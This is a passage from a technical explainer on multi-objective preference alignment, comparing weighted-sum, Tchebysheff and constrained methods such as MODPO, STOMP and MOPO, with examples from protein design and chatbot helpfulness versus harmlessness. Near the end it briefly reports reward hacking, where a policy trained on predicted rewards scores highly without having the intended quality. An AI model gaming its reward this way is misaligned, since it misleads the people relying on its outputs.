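The last term is a *margin* that brings in the other rewards, which come from reward models. To reach the same loss, the policy has to favour the preferred response by more if that response is also better on the other rewards, and by less if it is worse on them.

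In the lock example, suppose the pairs are labelled for harmlessness. B scores 1 more than A on harmlessness, so labellers prefer B 73% of the time, but B scores 1 less on helpfulness. With equal weights, the margin is −1, and the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.2\Delta + 1$ on pairs where B wins. To match the labels, this expression must equal the harmlessness gap of 1, so $\Delta = 0$. The odds of A against B therefore stay as they were in the reference model, as they should, because A and B have the same weighted sum. Raising the weight on harmlessness to 0.7 gives $\Delta = 4$, which raises the odds of B against A by a factor of $e^4$, about 55.

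MODPO first trains a reward model for each of the other objectives, then trains one language model for each set of weights. The reward models don't depend on the weights, so a developer who wants eleven trade-offs between two rewards trains one reward model and eleven language models. Training each language model takes about as much compute as ordinary DPO.

Some rewards have only scores and no preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues suggest labelling pairs at random in this case, which makes the loss computable by adding a dummy objective that has no influence on the trained policy. With random labels, the expected loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero, so $\beta\Delta$ has to equal the weighted difference in the real rewards.

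A simpler approach minimises a weighted sum of the DPO losses on each dataset, instead of combining the rewards. Zhou and colleagues use it as a baseline called DPO loss weighting. It doesn't generally optimise the weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose one response's reward is 4 higher than another's for helpfulness and 1 lower for harmlessness. Labellers prefer it 98% of the time on helpfulness and 27% on harmlessness. With equal weights on the two losses, the policy learns the average, 63%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.51. The equally weighted sum of the rewards has a gap of 1.5. Averaging the losses understates large gaps because a preference probability can't exceed 100%.

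*Property-Driven Protein Inverse Folding with Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* also builds competing objectives into DPO through a margin. The paper fine-tunes models that design a protein sequence to fold into a given shape, and the competing properties include solubility and heat stability.

### Two places for the smooth function

MODPO combines the objectives with a weighted sum, so the result is the same whichever step they are combined at. With smooth Tchebysheff scalarization, the choice of step changes the result because the function is not linear.

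*Response-level scalarization* computes a score for each response from its own rewards,

$$s(x,y) = -\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i (z_i - r_i(x,y))}{\mu}\right),$$

and trains the policy on $s$ as if it were an ordinary reward. *Objective-level scalarization* leaves the rewards alone. It first defines one complete training objective for each reward,

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

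and then minimises the smooth function of their shortfalls:

$$\min_\pi\; \mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i (z_i - J_i(\pi))}{\mu}\right).$$

Apart from the penalty, this is the distinction between expected utility and the utility of the expected rewards.

In their abstract, Bhatnagar and colleagues say that STOMP (Smooth Tchebysheff Optimization of Multi-Objective Preferences) scalarizes the multi-objective reinforcement learning problem itself rather than the rewards directly, which matches scalarization at the objective level. STOMP is an offline method, so it learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. It extends DPO by standardising each reward according to its observed distribution. Toolome, a directory of AI tools for biology, lists STOMP in its *Profluent Design Studio* entry as part of a commercial protein engineering platform, which uses laboratory results from one round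 of designs to train the models for the next.

The abstract gives no loss function and no rule for setting the weights or the ideal point, and several losses would fit its description. The optimum derived below is for the general objective-level problem, which STOMP's own loss may not match.

### Training on a score for each response

At the response level, the DPO formula applies unchanged with $s$ as the reward, and the best policy is

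$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In the lock example with equal weights, an ideal point of (1, 1), $\beta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, A and B each score −0.501 and C scores −0.369. The gap of 0.131 multiplies the odds of C against A by $e^{0.131/\beta} = e^{1.31}$, or about 3.7. If the reference model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, C ends up with a probability of 0.65.

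DPO trains on labelled pairs, so the developer has to turn the scores into labels. One way is to use the score gap to set how often each response wins. C should then beat A in $\sigma(0.131)$, or 53.3%, of their comparisons, and training on labels in this proportion recovers the policy above. The random-label version of MODPO's loss does the same with the scores in the margin.

Always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner makes training ignore the size of the score difference. If C always beats A and B, a larger gap between C and the others always lowers the loss, so training pushes C's probability toward 100%, whatever the values of $\beta$ and $\mu$. At $\mu = 1$, A's score is only 0.019 higher than C's. Training on the scores themselves would still produce C 29% of the time, but training on fixed winners would push C's probability toward zero.

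In *ST-PARM*, Yin and Shen similarly object to deterministic preference labels in protein design, where measurements are noisy, because such labels can amplify the noise of an uncertain evaluator. Their method builds the smooth Tchebysheff function into a small reward model, which steers a frozen protein language model during generation according to a trade-off the user specifies. This appears to be response-level scalarization, since the reward model scores individual sequences.

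### The optimum when whole objectives are combined

At the objective level, the smooth function applies to averages over all responses, so no single response has a score of its own. The best policy still has a simple form. To find it, start with an identity for the log-sum-exp function. For any numbers $s_1, \dots, s_m$,

$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{s_i}{\mu}\right) = \max_{\alpha}\left[\sum_i \alpha_i s_i + \mu H(\alpha)\right], \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i,$$

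where the maximum is over weights $\alpha$ that are not negative and add up to 1. The proof is the same algebra as in DPO. If $\alpha^*$ has entries proportional to $\exp(s_i/\mu)$, the expression in brackets equals the left side minus $\mu\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, \alpha^*)$, so $\alpha^*$ is the best choice. With weighted shortfalls of 0.24 and 0.26 and $\mu = 0.1$, for example, the best weights are about 0.45 and 0.55. The weighted average is then 0.251 and the entropy term adds 0.069, which gives 0.320, the value of the smooth function.

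The entropy term rewards spreading the weight across the shortfalls, and $\mu$ sets by how much.

Qiu and colleagues rewrite the smooth rule as a maximum over weights to suit reinforcement-learning algorithms that explore using optimistic estimates. In their setting, the ideal values are unknown maxima over policies, so the problem takes a min-max-max form, with a minimum over the policy, a maximum over the weights and a maximum over the policies that determine the ideal point. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form for policies that must satisfy safety constraints.

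Applied to the KL-penalised objectives, the identity turns the problem into

$$\min_\pi\; \max_\alpha\; \left[\sum_i \alpha_i \lambda_i \left(z_i - J_i(\pi)\right) + \mu H(\alpha)\right].$$

If the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses, the expression in brackets is convex in the policy and concave in $\alpha$. A minimax theorem then allows the minimum and maximum to change places. For fixed $\alpha$, the best policy maximises $\sum_i \alpha_i \lambda_i J_i(\pi)$. All the $J_i$ contain the same KL penalty, so this sum equals a positive constant times

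$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \omega_i r_i(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\alpha_i \lambda_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j \lambda_j}.$$

This is the usual weighted-sum objective, and the first step of the DPO derivation gives its optimum. Putting in the best $\alpha$ as well, the solution satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i \omega_i r_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \omega_i \propto \lambda_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i (z_i - J_i(\pi^*))}{\mu}\right).$$

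The best policy is therefore always a weighted-sum policy. The developer chooses $\lambda$, and the weights $\omega$ depend on both $\lambda$ and the shortfalls, with more weight on a reward when its shortfall is larger.

The adjustment can have a large effect. Suppose A and B are the only responses and the reference model gives A 80% of the time. A weighted sum with equal weights scores A and B the same, so training leaves A at 80%. The objective-level rule with equal $\lambda$, an ideal point of (1, 1) and $\beta = \mu = 0.1$ lowers the weight on helpfulness to about 0.436, which reduces A to about 53%.

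The result changes slightly if the developer smooths only the expected rewards and subtracts a single KL penalty outside the smooth function. The optimum is still a weighted-sum policy, but the products $\alpha_i \lambda_i$ no longer cancel against the penalty. With $m$ equally weighted rewards, these products sum to $1/m$, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $m$. With five rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would stay as close to the reference model as an ordinary weighted-sum policy with $\beta = 0.5$.

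### The two orders on the lock example

When A, B and C are all available and equally likely under the reference model, the example is symmetric between the two rewards. Equal $\lambda$ therefore gives equal $\omega$ at the objective level, and the optimum is the same as that of an equally weighted sum.

| Training objective | Probability of C | Probability of A and of B | Expected value of each reward |
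|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth function of each response's rewards | 65.0% | 17.5% | 0.435 |
| Smooth function of the penalised objectives | 15.5% | 42.2% | 0.484 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 15.5% | 42.2% | 0.484 |

The reference model gives C, the compromise, a third of the time. Response-level training roughly doubles that share, and objective-level training halves it. Both methods work as intended, and the objective-level policy has higher averages on both rewards, even after subtracting the penalty. But it is far more likely to give a user who asks about the lock either full instructions or a refusal.

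Weakening the KL penalty drives the two further apart:

| β | C, response level | C, objective level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The smoothing parameter $\mu$ also has different effects at the two levels. At the response level, lowering $\mu$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the share of C to 78%, and raising it to 1 cuts the share to 29%. At the objective level, $\mu$ has no effect here because symmetry keeps the two weights equal.

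Different preference weights don't help at the objective level either. Whatever $\lambda$ is, the policy has the weighted-sum form for some $\omega$, and C's share is

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{10\omega_1} + e^{10(1 - \omega_1)} + e^{4}}.$$

This is largest at $\omega_1 = 0.5$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ no preference weights give C more than about 15.5% of the time.

### One set of weights for every prompt

The weights $\omega$ depend on averages over the whole dataset, so prompts unrelated to locks can change the answer to the lock question. Suppose every prompt is about the lock, the responses are A and B, and the reference model gives each half the time. With equal $\lambda$, an ideal point of (1, 1) and $\beta = \mu = 0.1$, the trained model still gives A 50% of the time.

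Now suppose half of the prompts ask for poems, which the model writes harmlessly but not very well, so each poem scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. Average harmlessness is now high, and helpfulness has the larger shortfall. The rule therefore moves the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to about 0.546, and the probability of full instructions for opening the lock rises to about 71%, although nothing about the lock or the possible responses has changed.

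A developer may want this if only the averages matter. If each conversation has to be safe, the developer has a reason to combine rewards at the response level, where A's score depends only on A's own rewards and the ideal point. The developer could also measure harmlessness only on prompts where harm is possible, so that easy prompts don't hide poor results on difficult ones.

### Standardised rewards inside the loss

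In a DPO-style method, standardising the rewards also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. Dividing reward $i$ by its standard deviation $s_i$ in the objective changes the exponent of the optimal policy to $\sum_i \omega_i r_i/(s_i \beta)$. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, then $\beta = 0.1$ on the standardised rewards acts like $\beta = 0.04$ on the raw ones.

In the three-response example, with the ideal point scaled to match, C's share falls from 16% to about 4% at the objective level and rises from 65% to about 97% at the response level. Anyone comparing a method that standardises its rewards with one that doesn't should therefore tune $\beta$ separately for each. Otherwise, part of any difference may come from how far each policy has moved from the reference model.

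The ideal point also needs to be set with care. Jiang and colleagues note that it isn't readily available in reinforcement learning, so for their GraphAllocBench agent they use an estimate that changes during training. With an offline dataset of measured rewards, the developer can more easily start from the best observed values. Adding the same amount to both ideal values has no effect when the $\lambda$ values are equal, but an error in only one of them changes the result. In the example where the reference model produces only A and B, each half the time, setting the ideal value for harmlessness to 2 instead of 1 lowers the share of full instructions from 50% to about 6%.

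For the penalised objectives, the maximum of $J_i$ is the average of $\beta \log Z(x)$ for reward $i$ alone. When A, B and C are equally likely under the reference model, this maximum is about 0.89 rather than 1, because always giving the best response incurs a penalty.

### Finding the weights

The formula for the objective-level optimum is circular because the policy depends on the weights $\omega$ and $\omega$ depends on the policy. The obvious procedure is to train a policy for the current weights, measure its shortfalls, compute new weights and repeat.

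This procedure can fail to converge. In the example where the reference model gives A 80% of the time, suppose the weights start equal. The first policy also gives A 80% of the time, so harmlessness has the larger shortfall and the weight on helpfulness drops to 0.05. The next policy almost always gives B, so the weight on helpfulness jumps to 0.99, and the policy after that almost always gives A. The procedure keeps switching between these last two policies and never settles at the solution, where the weight on helpfulness is 0.436.

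Smaller steps prevent this. *Mirror descent*, in its usual form for weights that add up to 1, multiplies each weight by the exponential of a small step size times that objective's weighted shortfall, then rescales the weights. *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) applies mirror descent to the exact Tchebysheff rule and proves that the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log m / T}$, where $m$ is the number of objectives and $T$ the number of rounds. Going from 2 objectives to 100 therefore requires only about 6.6 times as many rounds for the same bound. The guarantee applies to an average over the rounds, and the paper's adaptive averaging gave better solutions in practice than conventional averaging.

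For an unrestricted policy there is a shortcut, because the developer can find the weights before training any policy. After the minimum and maximum change places, substituting the best policy for each $\alpha$ leaves

$$\max_\alpha\; \left[\sum_i \alpha_i \lambda_i z_i + \mu H(\alpha) - \beta \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \lambda_i\Big)\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log Z_\omega(x)\right]\right],$$

where $Z_\omega(x)$ is the average of $\exp(\sum_i \omega_i r_i(x,y)/\beta)$ over responses from the reference model. The expression is concave and has only as many variables as there are rewards. A developer could sample responses from the reference model, score them, solve for $\alpha$ and then run MODPO once with the resulting $\omega$. MPO takes the same approach to the max-min rule.

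The exponential makes the average hard to estimate. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a combined reward of 1 gets $e^6$, or about 400, times the weight of one with 0.4, so a few rare responses can dominate the estimate. An offline dataset also may not come from the reference model, in which case the average would need a correction. For instance, proteins that a laboratory chose to test may differ a lot from those the language model would generate.

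### Reaching the non-convex parts

Bhatnagar and colleagues motivate STOMP by the weighted sum's failure to reach non-convex parts of the Pareto front. For an unrestricted random policy, however, every optimum of objective-level scalarization is also the optimum of a weighted sum. This agrees with the convexity argument, which shows that the front of the penalised objectives has no non-convex parts. Objective-level scalarization can still be the better tool, since it finds suitable weights by itself and gives the developer's preferences a clearer meaning.

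The same is true of other rules based on average rewards. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one reward subject to minimum levels for the others, with the usual KL penalty. Each constraint on an average reward acts through a multiplier, which works as a weight. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model and the developer requires average harmlessness of at least 0.3, the best policy gives A 70% of the time. A weighted sum with a weight of about 0.52 on helpfulness and $\beta$ of about 0.05 gives the same policy. Safety constraints don't make the front non-convex either, since *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that the attainable values of its safe policies still form a convex polytope.

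Objective-level scalarization can reach solutions that a weighted sum can't when the policy can't mix responses freely. Suppose a network could represent only three policies: always A, always B and always C. The attainable set would then be three points, and exchanging the minimum and maximum would no longer be valid. All three policies have the same KL penalty, so the smooth rule selects always C, just as it does for single responses, while a weighted sum still can't. It is uncertain whether large language models face a similar restriction. If they don't, STOMP's advantage over weighted-sum methods would have to come from something else, such as its standardised rewards or better-chosen weights.

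Response-level scalarization does favour C with a fully random policy, at the price of lower average rewards on both objectives.

Protein design looks like a case where individual responses matter. A laboratory that needs an enzyme both active and specific can't use a batch in which half the enzymes are only active and the other half only specific. Yin and Shen say their field aims to generate candidates that are themselves Pareto-optimal, which is a property of each sequence rather than of an average. The order of scalarizing matters most when the best available compromises fall below the line between the extremes. If C scored 0.6 on both rewards, even the equally weighted policy would produce C about 58% of the time.

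## What have experiments in preference alignment shown?

In the main experiments with STOMP, Bhatnagar and colleagues aligned three protein language models, which generate a protein one amino acid at a time, on three laboratory datasets that record how well variants of a protein perform. STOMP achieved the highest hypervolume in eight of the nine pairings of model and dataset. The researchers report this result for two kinds of evaluation, one based on existing measurements and the other on newly generated proteins.

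Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, names the proteins in Bhatnagar and colleagues' paper: DHFR, an enzyme that cells need to make the building blocks of DNA; PbrR, a bacterial protein that detects lead; and α-amylase, which breaks down starch. The site lists hypervolumes of 51.9, 14.61 and 144.1 for STOMP but gives no figures for other methods, so the size of STOMP's lead is unclear. The three hypervolumes can't be usefully compared with one another either, because hypervolume depends on the number of rewards, their scales and the reference point.

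If the nine settings were independent, a method would win at least eight of them by luck about 2% of the time against one equally good rival, and less often against several. But each dataset appears in three of the settings, and the same method will tend to win on models trained on the same data. If the choice of model made no difference, there would effectively be only three results, and a method would win all three by luck one time in eight against one equally good rival.

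The abstract doesn't name the baselines or describe any test on a chatbot. It also reports no test that separates the effect of the scalarization from that of the standardised rewards. Such a test would be informative because, for a policy that can mix responses freely, scalarizing whole objectives leads to a policy that also maximizes some weighted sum. A weighted-sum baseline with the same standardised rewards and an equally thorough search over weights would show how much the Tchebysheff rule contributes.

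### Estimating rewards from old measurements

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a trained model would do from data that the model didn't produce. The usual method reweights the data. If $q$ is the distribution that the $n$ measured proteins $y_1, \dots, y_n$ came from, the estimated average of reward $i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho_j\, r_i(y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho_j}, \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\pi(y_j)}{q(y_j)}.$$

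A protein therefore counts ten times as much if the trained model produces it ten times as often as $q$ does. The more the model has changed, the more the estimate depends on a few proteins. If a laboratory has measured 1,000 variants and training has made ten of them 100 times as likely relative to the rest, those ten carry about half the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum_j \rho_j)^2 / \sum_j \rho_j^2$, gives about 39, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 39 equally weighted measurements. Estimation is harder still when researchers picked the variants by hand, because nobody knows $q$ exactly.

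Generative evaluation samples new proteins from the trained model and scores them. Researchers can draw as many samples as they want, but no laboratory will have measured most of these proteins. Unless someone makes and tests them, the scores have to come from a predictor, which may be wrong about unfamiliar sequences.

The two evaluations have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is some evidence. The predictor's errors on new sequences don't affect the old measurements, and new sequences can be sampled even when few of those measurements are relevant. The evidence is weaker if the predictor was trained on the same dataset, because errors in that dataset would affect both evaluations.

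### Steering a frozen protein model

ST-PARM, a method from a preprint by Yin and Shen, adjusts a frozen protein language model's predictions as it generates a sequence. Suppose the user wants a more soluble protein, and the frozen model gives leucine a 30% probability of being the next amino acid and lysine 10%. If a small reward model favours lysine over leucine by 6 to 1, lysine becomes twice as likely as leucine. Yin and Shen train the reward model only once, whatever trade-off the user asks for.

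ST-PARM builds on *PARM*, a method for chatbots by Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025). An earlier system trained a separate reward model for each kind of preference and combined their outputs during generation. PARM uses a single reward model that takes the user's preferences into account. In ST-PARM, Yin and Shen add a training loss that gives less weight to ambiguous comparisons, new ways of constructing the training pairs, and the smooth Tchebysheff function.

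Yin and Shen tested ST-PARM on two protein design problems. The first was to write complete sequences for green fluorescent protein (GFP), trading fluorescence against stability. The second was to redesign part of a nanobody (a small antibody fragment) that binds the immune-signalling protein IL-6, trading stability against solubility. They report that on both problems ST-PARM covered more of the Pareto front than the baselines PARM and MosPro, and that its outputs followed the requested preferences more closely. The abstract gives no figures for these gains.

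ST-PARM differs from PARM in three ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from scalarization. If the measurements are noisy, giving less weight to ambiguous pairs could improve coverage by itself. The right ablation would replace ST-PARM's scalarization with a weighted sum and change nothing else.

The designs may also be less useful than their scores suggest. The nanobody's two rewards don't measure whether it still binds IL-6, yet the redesigned region includes CDR3, a loop that is often central to binding. For GFP, Yin and Shen's code evaluates stability with the TemBERTure model, so a high stability score is only a prediction. The researchers checked their results with other evaluators and screened the GFP designs for a plausible structure. The designs that passed still covered a broad range of trade-offs. But a protein can fold correctly without fluorescing,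 and the researchers present the screened designs as candidates for laboratory tests.

### Turning the exact Tchebysheff rule into a reward

How researchers turn the Tchebysheff rule into a reward can also affect training. In *The impact of reward scalarization and weight scheduling on optimization dynamics*, Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez (2026) compared a weighted sum, a weighted product and the exact Tchebysheff rule as rewards for a network that generates molecules as strings of characters. They ran every configuration with five random seeds.

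The rewards didn't come from human preferences. Software calculated each molecule's properties, and the researchers converted each property to a score between 0 (unacceptable) and 1 (fully satisfactory). The three rules then combined these scores. With two properties and equal weights, they give:

| Property scores | Weighted sum | Weighted product | Tchebysheff reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
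| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Tchebysheff reward is 1 minus the largest weighted shortfall. With two properties weighted 0.5 each, that shortfall can't exceed 0.5, so rewards range only from 0.5 for a useless molecule to 1 for one with no shortfall. With three equally weighted properties, they range only from 2/3 to 1.

This squeezing weakens the training signal. The method trains the network so that the log-probability of each molecule $X$ approaches its value under the original network plus $\sigma R(X)$, where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma$ sets its influence. The difference in $\sigma R(X)$ between a perfect molecule and a useless one is $\sigma$ under the weighted sum but only $\sigma/2$ under the Tchebysheff rule. At the same $\sigma$, the Tchebysheff version should therefore stay closer to the original network.

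Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez also set the reward to zero for any molecule too similar to an earlier one. Under the weighted sum, a useless new molecule and a near-copy of a perfect one both get zero. Under the Tchebysheff rule, the near-copy still gets zero but the useless new molecule gets 0.5, so the network can get half the maximum reward just by producing varied molecules.

Both problems come from the conversion into a reward, not from the rule itself, and rescaling the Tchebysheff reward to run from 0 to 1 would remove them. The reward would still be flat between (0, 0) and (1, 0), so if every molecule fails completely on one property, improving the other does not raise the reward. The weighted product has the same problem.

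The kink in the maximum matters less here because this training method never differentiates the reward. Smoothing might still help by giving some credit for the better property. Murillo-González and colleagues say more generally that Tchebysheff rules with fixed settings often suffer from severe gradient variance and instability in deep reinforcement learning.

The weighted product deserves more attention in chatbot research. In the lock example, it gives full instructions (A) and a refusal (B) a score of 0 and the compromise (C) a score of 0.4, so it selects C. No weighted sum can select C, and the weighted product does so without needing an ideal point or a smoothing parameter. However, it needs a meaningful zero for each reward, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide.

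### Chat models and the choice of training weights

Researchers testing chat models have mostly kept the weighted sum and tried to cover more trade-offs with it. *Panacea* (2024) is an exception, with versions for both the weighted sum and Tchebysheff scalarization. It trains a single language model for all preferences by inserting the chosen preference weights into small matrices added to the network's layers. Changing these preference weights adjusts the trade-off without retraining the model.

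*Panacea* proves in its appendix that, under its assumptions, both the weighted-sum and Tchebysheff versions can recover the whole Pareto front. The proof for the weighted sum relies on a language model's ability to represent random mixtures of policies. By this argument, the Tchebysheff version has no advantage in which average rewards it can reach. If it gave a better front in an experiment, that would have to be because it was easier to train, spread its outcomes better, or made up for a network that couldn't represent the required mixtures.

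In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park provide evidence that poor coverage can come from training. They trained one model that takes the desired weights from its prompt, for instance "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They drew the weights for each training prompt at random and compared different distributions for the draw. About 90% of draws from a distribution concentrated on balanced weights gave each of the two rewards between a quarter and three quarters of the weight, compared with only a third of draws from one concentrated near the extremes.

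Drawing mostly balanced weights worked well enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it made the front collapse, and drawing mostly extreme weights restored it. Both versions trained on a weighted sum, so weighted sums could reach the lost part of the front. A researcher who saw only the collapsed front, and then recovered the missing part with a Tchebysheff rule, might easily have credited the rule with reaching a non-convex part.

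Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution of weights during training. An adversary shifts it toward the weights for which the current model gets the lowest weighted reward, and the model then trains on those. In tests with up to three rewards on chat and summarisation data, MAESTRO had the best front on most tasks, with the largest gains in regions that a fixed distribution had left under-trained. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any baseline and about a tenth as many as training a separate model for each set of weights.

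A weighted reward can be low even when more training wouldn't help. With only A and B available in the lock example, the best possible weighted reward is the larger of the two weights. It is lowest, at 0.5, when the weights are equal, so the adversary would favour balanced weights even if the model were already optimal for every set of weights. If the attainable set is convex, the weights that minimise the best possible weighted reward also give the max-min policy. MAESTRO's adversary thus pushes training toward the trade-off that a Tchebysheff rule with equal weights and equal ideal values would select, although the model still optimises weighted sums.

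Lee and colleagues' overview of seven existing methods includes none with a Tchebysheff objective, and even *Panacea* appears in its weighted-sum form. A direct comparison between MAESTRO and the Tchebysheff rule would be useful, since MAESTRO addresses coverage gaps caused by training, and the Tchebysheff rule was designed for gaps caused by the shape of the Pareto front.

### Constraints and moving weights

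MOPO, the constrained method in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, learns directly from preference pairs, so its objectives and minimum levels are probabilities that labellers prefer the model's responses. Estimates of these probabilities from a limited dataset can be too optimistic, which would let the trained model fall below a minimum in use. MOPO therefore applies the constraints to a pessimistic estimate.

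The authors motivate the method with two artificial problems for which they know the true front. A policy sees a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and picks another number $y$ in the same range. In the first problem, the rewards are

$$r_1 = e^x + \sqrt{y} - y, \qquad r_2 = -\sin x - y^2.$$

In one study, policies trained with DPO missed large parts of the front, whether the preference data were labels from a single reward, pairs on which both rewards agreed, or labels from a weighted sum. A rule that maximised $r_1$ subject to a minimum for $r_2$ came close to the front.

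The first problem doesn't demonstrate a limit of weighted sums, however. The first reward is highest at $y = 0.25$ and the second at $y = 0$, so the Pareto-optimal choices are those between 0 and 0.25. Both rewards are concave in $y$, so each of these choices maximizes some weighted sum. A weight of 0.1 on $r_1$ selects about 0.06, equal weights select 0.15, and a weight of 0.9 selects 0.23. A policy misses the rest of the front only because it is trained with a single set of weights.

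The second problem is harder for weighted sums. Its first reward is $(x+y)^2$, and its second, $r_2$, falls along a logarithmic curve as $y$ rises. Both are convex in $y$, so for any given $x$ a weighted sum is highest at $y = 0$ or $y = 1$. If the policy has to make a single choice, all the values in between are Pareto-optimal, and a constraint on $r_2$ can select any of them. If the policy can choose at random, mixtures of the two extremes do better on average.

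MOPO's policies are random, so the multipliers on its constraints act as weights in a weighted sum of preference probabilities. Training raises a multiplier when its constraint isn't met. The authors report that MOPO earned higher rewards than its baselines on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and that its policies dominated the baselines' policies.

The multipliers are one way to change the weights during training. Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez tried several others in their molecule experiments: training on one property at a time in a repeating cycle, drawing new weights at random, and adjusting the weights based on a moving average of each property's scores. They cite earlier work on molecules in which a few objectives dominated a fixed weighted sum, and cycling through the objectives served as a remedy. The smooth Tchebysheff rule also changes the weights, but it bases them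 on the shortfalls, so it has a definite optimum. A repeating cycle doesn't optimize a single objective, and the final trade-off can depend on where in the cycle training stops.

Adaptive gradient methods such as MGDA also change the weights at each step. Jiang and colleagues note in their paper on SURF that these methods typically return one Pareto-stationary solution per run, which may not match the developer's preferences. In Hu and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, MGDA did find solutions in the gap that weighted sums left. But a developer who wants a particular balance of helpfulness and harmlessness needs a way to specify it, which Tchebysheff weights provide.

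### What can raise a hypervolume

Most of these studies measure success by the size or quality of the front, and several improvements can raise those measures. Suppose weighted-sum training produces two models with average rewards of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). With the reference point at (0, 0), their hypervolume is 0.32. The table shows three sets of models that another method might produce.

| Models | Hypervolume | Explanation |
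|---|---|---|
| The same two and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.41 | A compromise below the line between the extremes |
| The same two and (0.6, 0.6) | 0.48 | A compromise that equal weights would also select |
| (0.95, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.95) | 0.41 | Better extremes and no compromise |

Only the first row could indicate a non-convex part of the front. The last row has the same hypervolume to two decimal places, and the row with the largest gain requires only another weighted-sum run.

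The models in the last row dominate the original two, which counts against non-convexity as the explanation. Whatever the shape of the front, no attainable outcome can dominate one that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights. If a new method's model dominates a weighted-sum model, the weighted-sum run must have failed to reach its optimum or kept its model closer to the reference model. The same reasoning applies to MOPO's dominance over any baselines that use positive weights.

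The reference point can also determine which method wins, as it did for the lock responses. *An integrative approach to protein sequence design through multiobjective optimization* used a value of 4 on every axis for one set of objectives and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. Researchers can show whether the result depends on this choice by reporting the winner for several reference points, or they can publish every model's average rewards so others can recalculate the hypervolume.

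Noise usually raises hypervolume, because the measure is computed from the models that look best. With a single reward, if ten models are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the model with the highest estimate will appear about 0.077 better than it is. The bias is larger for methods that produce more models or have noisier estimates. Off-policy estimates are especially prone to it when they depend on a few measurements. Researchers can reduce the bias by using one set of data to select the models on the front and another to measure them.

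None of these corrections helps if the rewards are wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* warns that reinforcement learning on predicted rewards is especially vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly without having the intended quality. The Tchebysheff rule can worsen this if the faulty reward has the largest weighted shortfall, since training then concentrates on that reward. The review recommends reporting all undominated candidates and fixing the weights and thresholds before seeing the results. Hypervolume reference points could also be fixed in advance.

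### Testing for a non-convex part directly

To test whether a Tchebysheff rule reaches a non-convex part of a language model's front, researchers would first have to find out which outcomes weighted sums can reach. A fixed grid of weights isn't enough, because weights between two grid points may produce a compromise that the grid misses. Jiang and colleagues describe a standard alternative, *optimistic linear support*, which uses the outcomes found so far to pick each new set of weights.

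With two rewards, the search starts from two neighbouring outcomes, such as (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), and finds the weights that give them the same score. Here the weights are equal and both outcomes score 0.55. A model is then trained with those weights. If it reaches (0.6, 0.6), that outcome is added to the set, and the search repeats between it and each of the original two. If no outcome scores above 0.55, no weighted sum will find a better compromise between the two, and the search there ends.

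The researchers would then train with the Tchebysheff rule, using the same starting model, data and standardised rewards. A result of (0.5, 0.5) would be evidence of a non-convex part if the search had found nothing above 0.55, but if the search had found (0.6, 0.6), the Tchebysheff model would be worse. Both methods should also be allowed to move equally far from the reference model, because a weaker KL penalty can improve every reward at once.

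The difference to detect may be small. In this example, the compromise is 0.05 below the line on each reward. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, evaluating one response to each of 1,000 prompts gives each average reward a standard error of about 0.013, which is precise enough to distinguish the two models. But retraining the same model with a different random seed could change its rewards by more than 0.05, so the test would need several training runs of each method.

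Nobody appears to have published this test for a language model. The abstracts on STOMP and ST-PARM report higher hypervolume and broader coverage, but these results don't establish that any model lies below the line between two weighted-sum models. In the closest experiment, Jiang and colleagues tried several scalarization rules on GraphAllocBench, the city-planning benchmark, using fronts they knew to be highly non-convex. Smooth Tchebysheff scalarization gave the most robust hypervolume, ahead of alternatives including the exact Tchebysheff rule. But the benchmark's agent chose allocations deterministically, whereas a chatbot normally samples its responses.

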